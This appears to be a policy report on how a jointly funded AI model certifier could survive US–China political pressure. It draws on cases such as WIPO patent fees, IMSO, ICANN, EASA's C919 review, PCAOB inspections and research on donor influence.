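China's other known interventions are less dramatic but closer to the certifier's work. The government held talks with developers in July about limiting foreign access, and officials can now bar engineers from leaving the country. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says that foreign companies relying on Chinese models could suddenly stop receiving updates. A certifier could as easily lose access to the next model.

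### A government's own firms and its rival's

The US government restricted Anthropic within three days of a model's release but has left DeepSeek's listing unpublished for at least eleven months. The Chinese government reversed a $2 billion purchase of a company with Chinese roots, but it answered the Pentagon's June list with largely symbolic measures against American defence firms.

Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic can complain and sue, but China can cut off the supply of rare-earth minerals to American factories. Reuters cites that power as part of the background to the held-back listings.

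A government can tell its own country's developer to pay, not to pay, or to keep foreign inspectors out. It has no such authority over a company in the rival country, so it gives orders to people and businesses it does control. The United States cannot tell DeepSeek to withhold a fee, but it can tell American banks not to transfer the money and American inspectors not to do the work. It can also require a certificate for sales in the American market, though a Chinese developer with few American customers might ignore that requirement.

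On this evidence, the certifier's American income is more at risk from Washington, and its Chinese income is more at risk from Beijing. American sanctions against a Chinese payer would do more damage than most of what happened in 2026, but they would also make a Chinese response more likely.

### Whether findings or summits set the dates

Neither security findings nor diplomacy explains when governments acted in all the 2026 cases. If security findings determined the timing, a restriction would follow soon after officials learned of a problem. If diplomacy did, restrictions would be rare before summits and more common after them.

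| Date in 2026 | Action | Reason officials gave | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Pentagon posts the 1260H list and withdraws it | None for the withdrawal | Trump expects to visit China in April |
| Spring | China blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | National security | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing in May |
| 8 June | Pentagon reissues the 1260H list | Links to China's defence industry | The Beijing summit is over |
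| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Officials have learned of Amazon's report |
| 16 November | Commerce tightens rules on chips in overseas data centres | Chinese access to advanced computing | Nvidia scandal; Shenzhen summit three days away |
| 23 November | Commerce lists Megaspeed and six others | Risk of chip diversion | Nvidia scandal; Shenzhen summit four days past |

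The Fable order fits the first explanation best, because officials acted soon after hearing of a specific weakness. Their speed does not show that the weakness justified the response, and Sexton raises the possibility that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The 1260H list and the DeepSeek delay fit the second explanation. People with knowledge of the DeepSeek decision said the reason for the delay was diplomacy.

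The November chip rule suggests that Washington does not always avoid acting against Chinese interests before summits. Commerce said Treasury and National Security Council officials had directed and written the rule, and the Treasury was also running the AI talks with China. The Nvidia scandal had made inaction embarrassing at home. Trade diplomacy may therefore delay action against Chinese interests only until domestic pressure grows stronger.

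Beijing blocked the Manus deal within a few weeks of the May summit, so it didn't wait for a quiet period either. Officials may have just finished their investigation, or they may have wanted something to bargain with. Public evidence doesn't show which.

These cases are too few to estimate odds from. They all come from one year, one American administration and one trade truce, and accounts of the motives often rely on anonymous sources. The record also leaves out companies that complied quietly. Bloomberg obtained and published Lutnick's letter within four days, as Harvard Law Review notes, but a Chinese official's telephone call to a developer may never become public. Counting known cases could therefore make Beijing look more restrained than it is. Because both governments were trying to protect the truce, their restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do if it collapsed.

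### Warning signs

The certifier should review these signs before it sends each invoice and again before each inspection. Some will be false alarms, as the long wait over DeepSeek has been so far. The first group comes from a developer's own government:

- Officials ask for a voluntary limit. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a request. The certifier should ask its customers to tell it about such requests where the law allows.
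- The developer is fighting with its government over something else. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began months before the Fable order.
- Someone reports a new way round a model's safeguards, especially if the report goes to officials who had no part in the testing.
- Chinese authorities open an investigation into a developer's foreign dealings, or a developer's engineers suddenly cannot travel. Meta had months of warning about Manus between the first inquiry and the order.
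- A government that requires certificates starts to fund or license a domestic certifier.

The second group comes from the rival government:

- Officials have made an accusation or approved a listing but not acted on it. DeepSeek is in this position on both counts.
- A listing appears briefly and vanishes. The companies on the February version of the 1260H list had almost four months to prepare for the June one.
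- A truce or suspension is about to end. The trade truce and the suspension of Commerce's affiliates rule both run out on 10 January 2027.
- A scandal or a bill with a deadline makes delay embarrassing. In late November, several export-control bills were on course to join the year-end defence legislation.
- Officials quote the certifier's findings when they restrict a company. The certifier's Chinese or American customers may then face pressure to leave before anyone has touched a payment.

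## What happened in bodies that American and Chinese firms already pay

American and Chinese companies already pay some of the same organisations to handle their patents, keep their internet domains working and approve their aircraft. The companies kept paying after the US government blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and as it tightened chip export controls. These payments are the closest available test of the example certifier's finances, although none of the organisations examines anything quite like the weights of an unreleased model.

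### Patent fees at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs a system that lets a company pay a fee and file one application to start seeking patents in many countries. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* counts about 275,900 applications in 2025, including 73,718 from China and 52,617 from the United States. Huawei had the most published applications of any company, as it has every year since 2017, and the American chipmaker Qualcomm came third.

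The fees pay for almost everything WIPO does. WIPO (2026) reports income of 976.4 million Swiss francs across 2024 and 2025. Of that, 742.4 million came from these patent applications and only 36.5 million from member states. WIPO's *Report by the External Auditor on the Financial Statements* (2026) gives revenue of 497.6 million francs for 2025 alone.

WIPO receives an average of about 1,350 francs per patent application. At that average, Chinese applicants paid roughly 100 million francs in 2025 and American applicants paid 71 million. The real amounts will differ somewhat because the fee depends on the length of the application and some applicants get discounts. China owes 455,790 francs a year as a member state, and the United States owes 1,139,475. Chinese applicants therefore pay more than 200 times as much as their government, and American applicants pay about 60 times as much as theirs.

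WIPO charges a fee for international patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which has 158 member countries. Most applicants file through a national patent office, which collects WIPO's fee and passes it on. China's office received 78,648 applications in 2025, while applicants worldwide filed only 14,246 directly with WIPO. Beijing could therefore hold up most of the fees from Chinese applicants without forbidding anyone to pay, but that would also make it harder for Chinese companies to get patents abroad.

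In 2020 the United States and China fought over who would run WIPO. Wang Binying, a senior Chinese official at the agency, ran for director general. The United States strongly opposed her and had appointed a special envoy to counter China's influence at the UN, according to IPWatchdog (2020). Associated Press (2020) reported that the contest had become part of the two countries' dispute over the alleged theft of American technology. Daren Tang of Singapore beat Wang by 55 votes to 28 in the final round (WIPO, 2020). Chinese companies kept filing patent applications through WIPO, and Huawei remained the top filer even though it had been on the US Entity List since 2019.

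The US government has been a less reliable payer than American companies. WIPO's *Status of the Payment of Contributions as at April 30, 2026* (2026) shows that the United States still owed its contributions for 2025 and 2026, a total of 2.28 million francs. China owed only its 2026 contribution. The American debt was a third of what all member states owed, but less than half a per cent of WIPO's revenue for 2025. The same debt would have mattered much more to an agency that depended on member states' contributions.

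The United States could still leave WIPO. In January 2026 the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ordered American withdrawal from 66 bodies. WIPO was not among them, but the order says the review of other organisations is continuing.

WIPO differs from the example certifier mainly in what it learns, because it publishes most applications after 18 months and companies therefore decide what to reveal before they file. The US and Chinese governments can also block applications containing military secrets from going abroad. WIPO does not grant the patents or judge whether the inventions are safe, so it rarely gives a government a reason to retaliate. It also has far more customers than the certifier would. Huawei accounted for under 3 per cent of published applications in 2025, whereas the example certifier would lose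 10 per cent of its income if DeepSeek stopped paying.

### Satellite operators and the cost of oversight

The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) checks that satellite companies can carry distress calls from ships at all times, and the companies pay for this oversight. IMSO had 112 member states at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Financial Statements* (2026). One of the companies is Iridium, an American operator that received its letter of compliance on 19 December 2019, as MarineLink (2020) reported. The other is Inmarsat, a British operator now owned by the American company Viasat. Inmarsat signed a new contract in September 2025, according to IMSO's *Viasat+Inmarsat reaffirms commitment to GMDSS* (2025).

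China Transport Telecommunication Information Group (CTTIC), which offers a message service through China's BeiDou satellites, has qualified to join the satellite operators that pay the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), but it had not begun to pay by the end of 2024. IMO, the UN's shipping agency, found that the service met all its criteria and recognised it for distress calls. But IMSO (2025) says in its accounts for 2024 that it had not issued CTTIC's letter of compliance "due to pending implementation issues". Under IMSO's standard contract, a company's duty to pay starts with that letter. Unless IMSO has issued the letter since, it is not yet a proven example of American and Chinese operators funding the same inspector.

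The delay may have nothing to do with politics. Iridium waited 19 months for its letter after IMO recognised it in May 2018. CTTIC, which IMO recognised in November 2022, had waited about 25 months by the end of 2024. Technical problems could explain a difference of that size.

IMSO charges each company a fixed annual fee in pounds rather than a price per inspection. Its member states approve a budget and divide it among the companies under a formula, according to IMSO's standard contract, the *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026). The fees cover the cost of IMSO's work on the distress system, according to an earlier set of accounts (IMSO, 2024). If an inspection or an emergency meeting costs more than expected, IMSO can ask the company concerned to negotiate an extra payment.

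A similar formula would protect the example certifier's income but might drive away its remaining customers. Suppose the Chinese developers stopped paying their $30 million and the certifier still had to raise $100 million. If it divided the bill among the others in proportion to what they already paid, the American developers' share would rise 43 per cent, from $60 million to about $86 million, and some of them would probably leave too.

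IMSO's authority comes from its own convention, the main treaty on safety at sea and a contract with each company. The contract contains several provisions that an AI certifier could copy:

- A company must provide whatever technical information IMSO needs for its oversight. IMSO has to keep it confidential and needs the company's written consent before it shares any of it with member states.
- If a company seems to be breaking the rules, IMSO first sends a confidential warning, then a letter of non-compliance. If neither works, it recommends what IMO should do.
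- IMO decides whether to suspend or remove the company. The company can ask the government that sponsored it to take its case to IMO's secretary-general.
- A company that wants to stop providing the service must give five years' notice, and IMO has to endorse its departure.

IMSO inspects and collects the money, while governments make the decision most likely to offend one of them. A certifier with the same arrangement could more easily stay out of politics, but governments might keep certifying a dangerous model for diplomatic reasons. AI developers would also be hard to persuade to promise five years' notice, because the certifier could not tell them what it would be testing five years later.

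The United States left IMSO off its January 2026 list of international organisations to withdraw from. IMSO has an easier task than an AI certifier, because almost every country with ships wants distress calls to get through, and a failure soon becomes obvious. Governments agreed on the criteria before the companies applied. IMSO needs to know how an operator would restore a failed service, but that information would not let a rival copy the operator's whole business, whereas an AI firm's model weights might.

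### Domain fees at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names. It collects fees from registrars, which sell individual names, and from registries, which run domain endings. The registries that pay it include Verisign, the American company that runs .com, and Jiangsu Bangning, the Chinese company that runs .top.

ICANN is a private non-profit corporation in California, so it charges fees under contracts rather than a treaty. It raised its fees for registries in January 2025 and for registrars that July, according to ICANN's *FY26 Budget* (2025). The trade site Domain Incite reports that ICANN then expected $161.4 million for its operations in the financial year ending June 2026, $11.6 million more than budgeted. The extra money came from growth in domain transactions.

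Unlike WIPO, ICANN is an American corporation and has to obey US sanctions itself, even when a customer and the customer's bank are both abroad. In 2012 it told applicants for new domain endings that it could not serve anyone on the Treasury's SDN List without a licence. It had obtained licences for unlisted applicants from sanctioned countries, but warned that the Treasury might refuse future requests.

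Those licences were for countries under broad US sanctions, such as Iran. The United States has no comparable ban on dealing with China, so a Chinese registry can normally pay ICANN without a licence. If the Treasury blocked DeepSeek, a certifier in California would need a licence to keep serving it, no matter which staff or banks the certifier used.

ICANN is incorporated in the United States, but it has refused a request from a government friendly to the US. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru. ICANN refused two days later, saying it had to remain neutral. In July 2024 it formally accused a Chinese customer, the operator of .top, of breaching its contract by failing to deal properly with phishing reports. ICANN could make both decisions without asking a council of governments. But American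 law did not require it to grant Ukraine's request, and refusing would have been harder if the US Treasury had ordered it to act.

ICANN can get registries to pay because a domain ending is of little use if ICANN removes it from the internet's central directory. The example certifier would have no such power over a model, which works just as well without a certificate. ICANN also needs to see much less than a certifier testing a frontier model would. It needs registration records and technical data, and has no reason to look inside Verisign's or Jiangsu Bangning's most valuable software.

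### Aircraft certification in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined a Chinese company's technology in much more depth than ICANN has. Boeing pays EASA to approve its airliners for Europe, and the same European rules require the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) to pay for the review of its C919, a narrowbody jet that competes with the Boeing 737. The charges depend on the type and size of the aircraft and the work involved, not on whether the manufacturer is American or Chinese.

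EASA's authority comes from EU law, and no European airline can buy the C919 until EASA approves it. COMAC therefore has a strong commercial reason to admit the inspectors. The Chinese government has also already agreed to the process. According to Avioradar, an EU-China aviation safety agreement has provided the framework for the review since 2020, two years before China's own regulator certified the C919.

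EASA's inspectors have had a good deal of access. Aviation A2Z (2026) reported in January that EASA test pilots had flown a China Eastern Airlines C919 from Shanghai. Air Data News, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that EASA technicians and pilots are in the city almost permanently and were asking for more test flights in the third of the review's four stages. China's aviation regulator has asked airlines to help.

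None of this has made the review quick. EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said in 2025 that certification would take another three to six years (South China Morning Post, 2025). That would be 2028 to 2031, six to nine years after China certified the aircraft. An AI developer could release many new models in that time, so it would not wait for a certifier that worked at EASA's speed.

Relations with Washington have affected COMAC in other ways. The company has largely avoided asking America's Federal Aviation Administration to approve the C919, according to Air Data News. The aircraft also depends on engines from a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. In the spring of 2025, Washington suspended export licences for technology that COMAC needed, then restored them that July. It could therefore have stopped production without touching the fee or telling EASA to do anything.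 American chip controls could similarly harm a Chinese AI developer with a valid certificate.

EASA has also disagreed with the FAA, Boeing's home regulator. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Boeing's fee did not oblige EASA to accept the FAA's decision. EASA could be strict because Boeing needed the European market and EASA would survive the loss of any one manufacturer.

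Neither China nor the United States has a vote in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so they do not jointly control it. Both accept its reviews because Europe buys a lot of aircraft. Aircraft are also easier to inspect than AI models in some respects. Engineers have had decades to agree on what makes an airliner safe, and a pilot can't copy China's C919 by flying it, whereas someone inspecting a model might be able to copy the model.

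### Paying for American audit inspections while China refused them

Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges paid fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which could not inspect their auditors. The board's job is to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, and required listed companies to pay it a support fee in proportion to their market value. This fee provided most of its 2025 budget of about $400 million.

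Large foreign companies, including Chinese ones, must pay the PCAOB's fee. The PCAOB forbids an accounting firm to sign a clean audit opinion for a client whose fee is overdue. A large Chinese company that stayed listed in New York for years and kept filing clean audited accounts therefore almost certainly paid, though this is an inference from the rules, not from payment records.

The money did not give the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) full access to auditors in China. Those auditors generally refused inspections, arguing that handing over their working papers would break Chinese law and might disclose state secrets, according to Conventus Law's *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors based in China*. A 2013 memorandum between American and Chinese regulators gave the PCAOB only restricted access. In September 2022, the board could still inspect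 everywhere it needed to except mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022).

Congress had by then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which would ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if the PCAOB was unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The three-year count began in 2021, when the PCAOB formally found that China and Hong Kong were blocking its inspections.

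On 26 August 2022, the two governments' regulators reached a new agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and question the auditors. The board then sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. In Hong Kong, the inspectors could examine the mainland firm's papers without working on the mainland.

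In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China and Hong Kong, which reset the three-year count. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, thanked Chinese officials for making sure that year's inspections were fully compliant. Congress soon shortened the period to two years, so China would have less time to negotiate if it blocked the inspectors again.

The agreement changed what the PCAOB could see. Chinese companies owed the fee both before and after it. American regulators eventually got access because they could take away something worth far more to the companies than the fee, but full inspections still came nine years after the 2013 memorandum.

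The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but it works under the SEC and serves American investors. China was therefore letting a rival's regulator inspect its auditors, whereas the example certifier would offer both countries a share in a neutral body. However, losing security plans or model weights would be more dangerous than losing audit papers, which describe a company's finances. No stock market requires developers to show their security plans or weights to anyone, either.

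The example certifier could easily repeat the PCAOB's mistake. If Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek paid an annual membership fee while Beijing delayed permission for inspections, the certifier would collect $30 million from China but have no useful findings to report about Chinese models. Its managers might be tempted to stay quiet, because complaining could cost them the money. They should avoid this by charging most of the fee when testing begins and refusing to certify any developer whose government has not let the inspectors in.

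### Testing Nvidia's chips for export

Washington chose private laboratories in the United States to check chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, lets companies apply to sell the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to China. A third-party laboratory must first confirm that each shipment has the technical specifications the exporter described, and may do so by testing a sample it picks from the batch.

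The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do its testing there and be free of Chinese control. It cannot own part of the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, and its only permitted benefit from the export is "the fees they are paid for their testing service". The rule does not set the fee or specify who must pay it. The exporter would normally hire the laboratory but could pass the cost on to its Chinese customer.

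Commerce issued the rule under the same 2018 law as the Entity List, without first asking for public comment. The department can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Any exporter using that laboratory then loses the easier licensing terms until it names another. Exporters could cope if several laboratories qualified. But if Washington stopped recognising certificates from a single international certifier, American developers would have no substitute, and all of them would lose the benefit of having paid.

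Politics had shaped this arrangement from the start, because the rule reversed an earlier policy of normally refusing such sales. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Testing in the United States may have had a financial purpose as well as reflecting distrust. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory takes them through customs, where Washington can charge a tariff.

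Commerce's objections still suggest what the US government would want from an AI certifier. The department objected to Chinese control, financial ties and testing outside the United States, but not to a private tester funded by fees from the companies it serves. The example certifier could avoid the first two objections, but a certifier based in a third country would face the third unless it tested American models in the United States.

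The comparison is limited because checking a chip is a narrow job. The laboratory measures the chip's computing speed and memory against published limits and does not have to decide whether the chip is safe. China also has no vote on the standard or the laboratory, and it is very unlikely to let a similar American laboratory decide whether DeepSeek could release a model.

### How paying differs from access

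Companies' fees have proved harder for politics to interrupt than access to their secrets or their governments' own contributions.

| Body | What kind of body it is | Do American and Chinese firms both pay? | What it examines | What happened when politics intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | UN agency under a treaty | Yes | Inventions that applicants have agreed to publish | Governments fought over its leadership, and the US paid its dues late |
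| IMSO | Treaty body | Not at the end of 2024 | Operators' technical and emergency arrangements | IMO, not IMSO, decides whether to remove a provider |
| ICANN | Private corporation in California | Yes | Registries' technical performance and records | It needs US licences to serve some customers, and it refused Ukraine's request |
| EASA | EU regulator | Yes, under its charging rules | The aircraft and its design | COMAC avoided US certification, but European testing continued |
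| PCAOB | Private corporation under a US regulator | Yes, under US law | Auditors' confidential papers | China refused inspections until its companies risked losing their US listings |
| H200 laboratories | Private US laboratories | Not required | Samples of chips before export | Commerce excluded foreign laboratories and can disqualify any American one |

These examples probably make joint funding look easier than it is. Most are organisations that survived long enough to publish accounts, and a certifier that failed before it billed anyone would leave little trace. US law also gave blacklisted companies no reason to stop most of these payments. If Huawei had been blocked by the Treasury instead of placed on the Entity List, it might have stopped paying WIPO.

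Even so, there is fairly strong evidence that a shared fee is politically tolerable. Chinese patent applicants pay about 100 million francs a year to an agency that Washington fought to keep from coming under Chinese leadership, and neither government has stopped them. That is more than three times the $30 million the example certifier would collect from China, even before converting francs into dollars, so the amount is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

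A certifier's access to what it inspects depends on a bargain separate from its funding. EASA got its pilots into the C919 because COMAC wanted to sell in Europe and China had signed an aviation agreement. Companies had funded the PCAOB for years, but it needed both a threat to their listings and an agreement with Chinese regulators before it could do its job. The example certifier would need something similar, such as a rule that no uncertified model could be sold to European governments, along with written permission from the US and Chinese governments for the inspections. Without a market that required the certificate, developers could refuse the most intrusive tests.

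A treaty would help the certifier most with permission to inspect. It could set out in advance what inspectors may see, who may read their reports and what happens if a government blocks a visit. IMSO's contracts already work within such a framework. But a treaty also gives governments seats, votes and elections to fight over, as they did at WIPO, and the US and China have not agreed on a common AI standard. Standards bodies have had trouble too. American engineers pulled back from work with Huawei over concerns about what they could say to its staff, not over membership fees.

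A private certifier could start much sooner. ICANN shows that a private body can take money from both countries, discipline a Chinese customer and refuse a government's request, but also that it remains subject to the laws of the country where it is incorporated. Incorporating in Switzerland rather than California would reduce the certifier's exposure to American sanctions, but it would not give its inspectors the right to enter American or Chinese laboratories.

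The certifier could begin as a private body that tests models by prompting them, which puts the fewest secrets at risk, and charge modest fees. It should wait to charge the larger fees for inspecting weights and security until both governments have agreed to the inspections. Otherwise it would be hiring staff and spending developers' money on visits that either government could block.

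## Testing whether company fees carry state influence

US officials could object that a fee from DeepSeek is really Chinese government money, and Chinese officials could make the equivalent objection to a fee from OpenAI. A fee carries state influence if the government supplies the money, decides whether the company pays, or threatens to stop the payment in order to change the certifier's staff, standards or findings.

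A government could subsidise fees for years without asking for anything in return, or stop them over a trade dispute unrelated to the certifier. A threat meant to influence the certifier's decisions is more harmful than either, because the certifier could then issue wrong certificates while its accounts looked normal.

| What the government does | Evidence that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
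|---|---|---|
| Supplies the money | A grant for certification in the company's accounts or a public budget | The company would have paid anyway |
| Decides whether the company pays | An order, or rival companies from one country all stopping in the same week | They share a complaint about the price |
| Influences staffing | Managers hire a country's nationals over better-ranked candidates after its companies threaten to leave | The selection panel ranked the candidates badly |
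| Influences standards | A draft requirement disappears after companies repeat their government's objection to it | The requirement was technically unsound |
| Influences findings | A manager overrules the testers after hearing from a payer or an official | The testers made a mistake |

Pass rates would be weak evidence of state influence because the certifier would test so few models. Suppose 9 of 12 American models pass, but only 3 of 6 Chinese ones. If nationality made no difference, the Chinese models would still fall at least that far behind about 29 per cent of the time. The certifier would learn more by removing developers' names from a sample of test records and asking a second team to judge them again. It should also record every case in which a manager changes a tester's verdict, and why.

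### State shareholdings in Chinese and American developers

The Chinese state invests in AI much more often than it used to. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, cites PitchBook data showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. These figures count deals, so they do not measure how much of any company the state owns.

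The Chinese state appears to own a tiny share of DeepSeek. The company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. China's National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion yuan, according to TrendForce, a market research firm, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed 20 billion and the internet company Tencent contributed 10 billion. A regulatory filing cited by the data provider Sacra implies that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan after the round. If the fund paid the same price per share as the other investors, it owns about 0.3 per cent of the company, and its share of a $10 million certification fee would be less than $30,000.

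The fund's terms are more revealing than the size of its stake. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. These details come from a report in The Information, which Reuters could not immediately verify, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.

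Ownership figures can make a Chinese company look more independent of the state than it is. A 0.3 per cent shareholder cannot outvote Liang, but Beijing can control a company's money without owning shares. Lazarus reports that in late April, China's planning agency told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American investment without its permission. The agency could also require companies to get its permission before paying certification fees.

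Zhipu's public investors answer to different local governments. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI secures $140 million investment from Shanghai state funds* (2025) also lists investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing. City funds often invest to attract jobs and industry, so they may care little about how a certifier in Geneva writes its standards. The central government might care, but it could instruct Zhipu without going through the funds.

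The US government, too, has discussed owning part of the country's AI developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns could fund something like a dividend to every household. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to its account in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told NOTUS that the company was not in such talks, and no later report shows the government acquiring a stake in either developer.

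The idea is less far-fetched than it once was. The administration has invested directly in at least ten companies, NOTUS reports. It often took the shares in return for federal money that companies were originally supposed to get without giving up equity, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

If the government owned 5 per cent of every American payer, its share of their $60 million in fees would be only $3 million. The larger problem is that the government would profit when the certifier approved their models. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, so a 5 per cent stake could be worth $50 billion. If a refused certificate cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the government's stake would lose $1 billion, ten times the certifier's annual budget. Axios' *OpenAI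 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes the same conflict when the government itself decides whether to restrict an OpenAI model.

Some stakes would give the government more direct control. The Financial Express lists government representatives on company boards among the options. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a "golden share" that already lets the government veto factory closures and some other decisions at one company, though officials may not want the same from AI developers. A veto over which outside testers a developer may hire would matter much more to the certifier than an ordinary 5 per cent stake.

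### What research on donors has found

The legal scholar Daugirdas, in *Funding Global Governance*, argues that international bodies rely too much on voluntary contributions that donors earmark for purposes they choose. She worries most about setting standards, where a donor may want to protect its own industries, and evaluating member states, where staff may hold back criticism to avoid losing money. Both concerns apply to an AI certifier, which would set standards and judge companies that governments care about.

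In her clearest example, the UN in 2016 included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on its list of parties to armed conflicts that had committed grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut money for UN counter-terrorism and humanitarian programmes unless the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, removed the coalition. He removed it, and said publicly that millions of other children would have suffered if countries had stopped paying. The money at risk did not fund the list, so giving the list a separate budget would not have protected the UN from this threat. A certifier with a separate budget for testing could be threatened in the same way.

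But dependence on donors does not always stop an organisation from criticising governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) gets more than 80 per cent of its funding from voluntary contributions and rarely criticises a member state in public. The UN human rights office criticises governments often, although voluntary contributions made up 63 per cent of its $179 million budget in 2019. Daugirdas points out that criticism is an essential part of the human rights commissioner's job. A certifier might therefore resist pressure better if it had to publish every refusal.

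Donors also try to influence whom an organisation hires. Some have made gifts to the WHO conditional on jobs for their own nationals, and its legal office screens agreements for such conditions. In *Who Are Staffing the UN Organizations?*, Huangfu, Li and Wu analysed official UN data from 1996 to 2019 and found that hiring responds to voluntary contributions. Gui (2024) interviewed UN officials, who described governments using financial contributions, personal networks and training programmes to place their candidates.

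Leadership also helps explain these patterns. In 25 UN bodies between 1996 and 2022, countries had more staff in an organisation while one of their nationals led it. Money can also help decide who leads. The head of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has always been an American, which Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025) links to the large US share of UNICEF's voluntary funding.

A softened judgement would be worse for a certifier than a biased appointment. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, looks for similar softening at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments on condition that they change their policies. The paper compares the conditions in up to 314 lending arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, whose votes the major powers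 wanted, received about 30 per cent fewer conditions than others. The paper infers that the IMF's largest shareholders traded easier terms for influence on the council. This is evidence that powerful funders can soften an expert body's demands, although these funders also hold most of the IMF's votes.

Earmarked money can also make an organisation perform worse without biasing it. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied the costs and results of World Bank projects, then extended the analysis to five other development organisations. Across 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020, earmarked funding was associated with worse performance. They attribute this largely to donors' extra reporting demands. A certifier could have the same problem if every customer wanted its own report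 format and security audit.

### How far this applies to fees

A company that pays a fee has less bargaining power over the certifier than a donor does. It pays a published price for the same tests as its competitors, and it loses its certificate if it stops paying. This weakens any threat to leave as long as customers or regulators insist on the certificate. The threat becomes more credible if the company's own government will accept a domestic certificate instead.

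Company money is more dangerous in another respect, because a company has a direct interest in the result of its own test. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid those auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

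A government could exploit the same weakness. If testers already hesitate to fail a large customer, officials who want a lenient result may not need to ask for one. This influence would not show up in letters or meeting notes.

The WHO treats companies as a greater risk than governments when it sets standards. Daugirdas notes that the WHO may not accept money from private companies for that work but has no equivalent rule for governments. Under the WHO's rule, the example certifier could not use developers' fees to write its standard. It could partly follow the rule by charging companies only for tests and funding the standard from other sources.

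Secrecy is a problem with both sources. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2025), which reviews how UN organisations work, found that their governing bodies have limited knowledge of the donor agreements that managers accept. The certifier could avoid this by publishing its contracts and price list, with only technical secrets removed.

### China's subsidies for patent fees

Some of the fees that Chinese companies have paid to WIPO, the UN patent agency, came from the Chinese state. China subsidised patents for years, partly to encourage innovation and partly because officials had targets for the number of applications. From 2009 a central fund helped smaller firms and research institutes to patent abroad, paying up to 100,000 yuan per country for up to five countries. Many local governments added their own subsidies, including for applications through WIPO.

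Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in *Patent Statistics* (2015) that the subsidies had raised patent counts in China by more than 30 per cent. That figure should not be applied to WIPO's income, but it shows that public money could change how much companies filed.

China later withdrew the support. In January 2021 its patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to phase out their remaining payments for granted patents by 2025. Chinese applicants still filed more applications through WIPO in 2025 than the roughly 69,000 they had filed in 2020, so by then companies evidently had their own reasons to pay. Withdrawing the subsidies to put pressure on WIPO would therefore have had little effect on the total number of Chinese applications.

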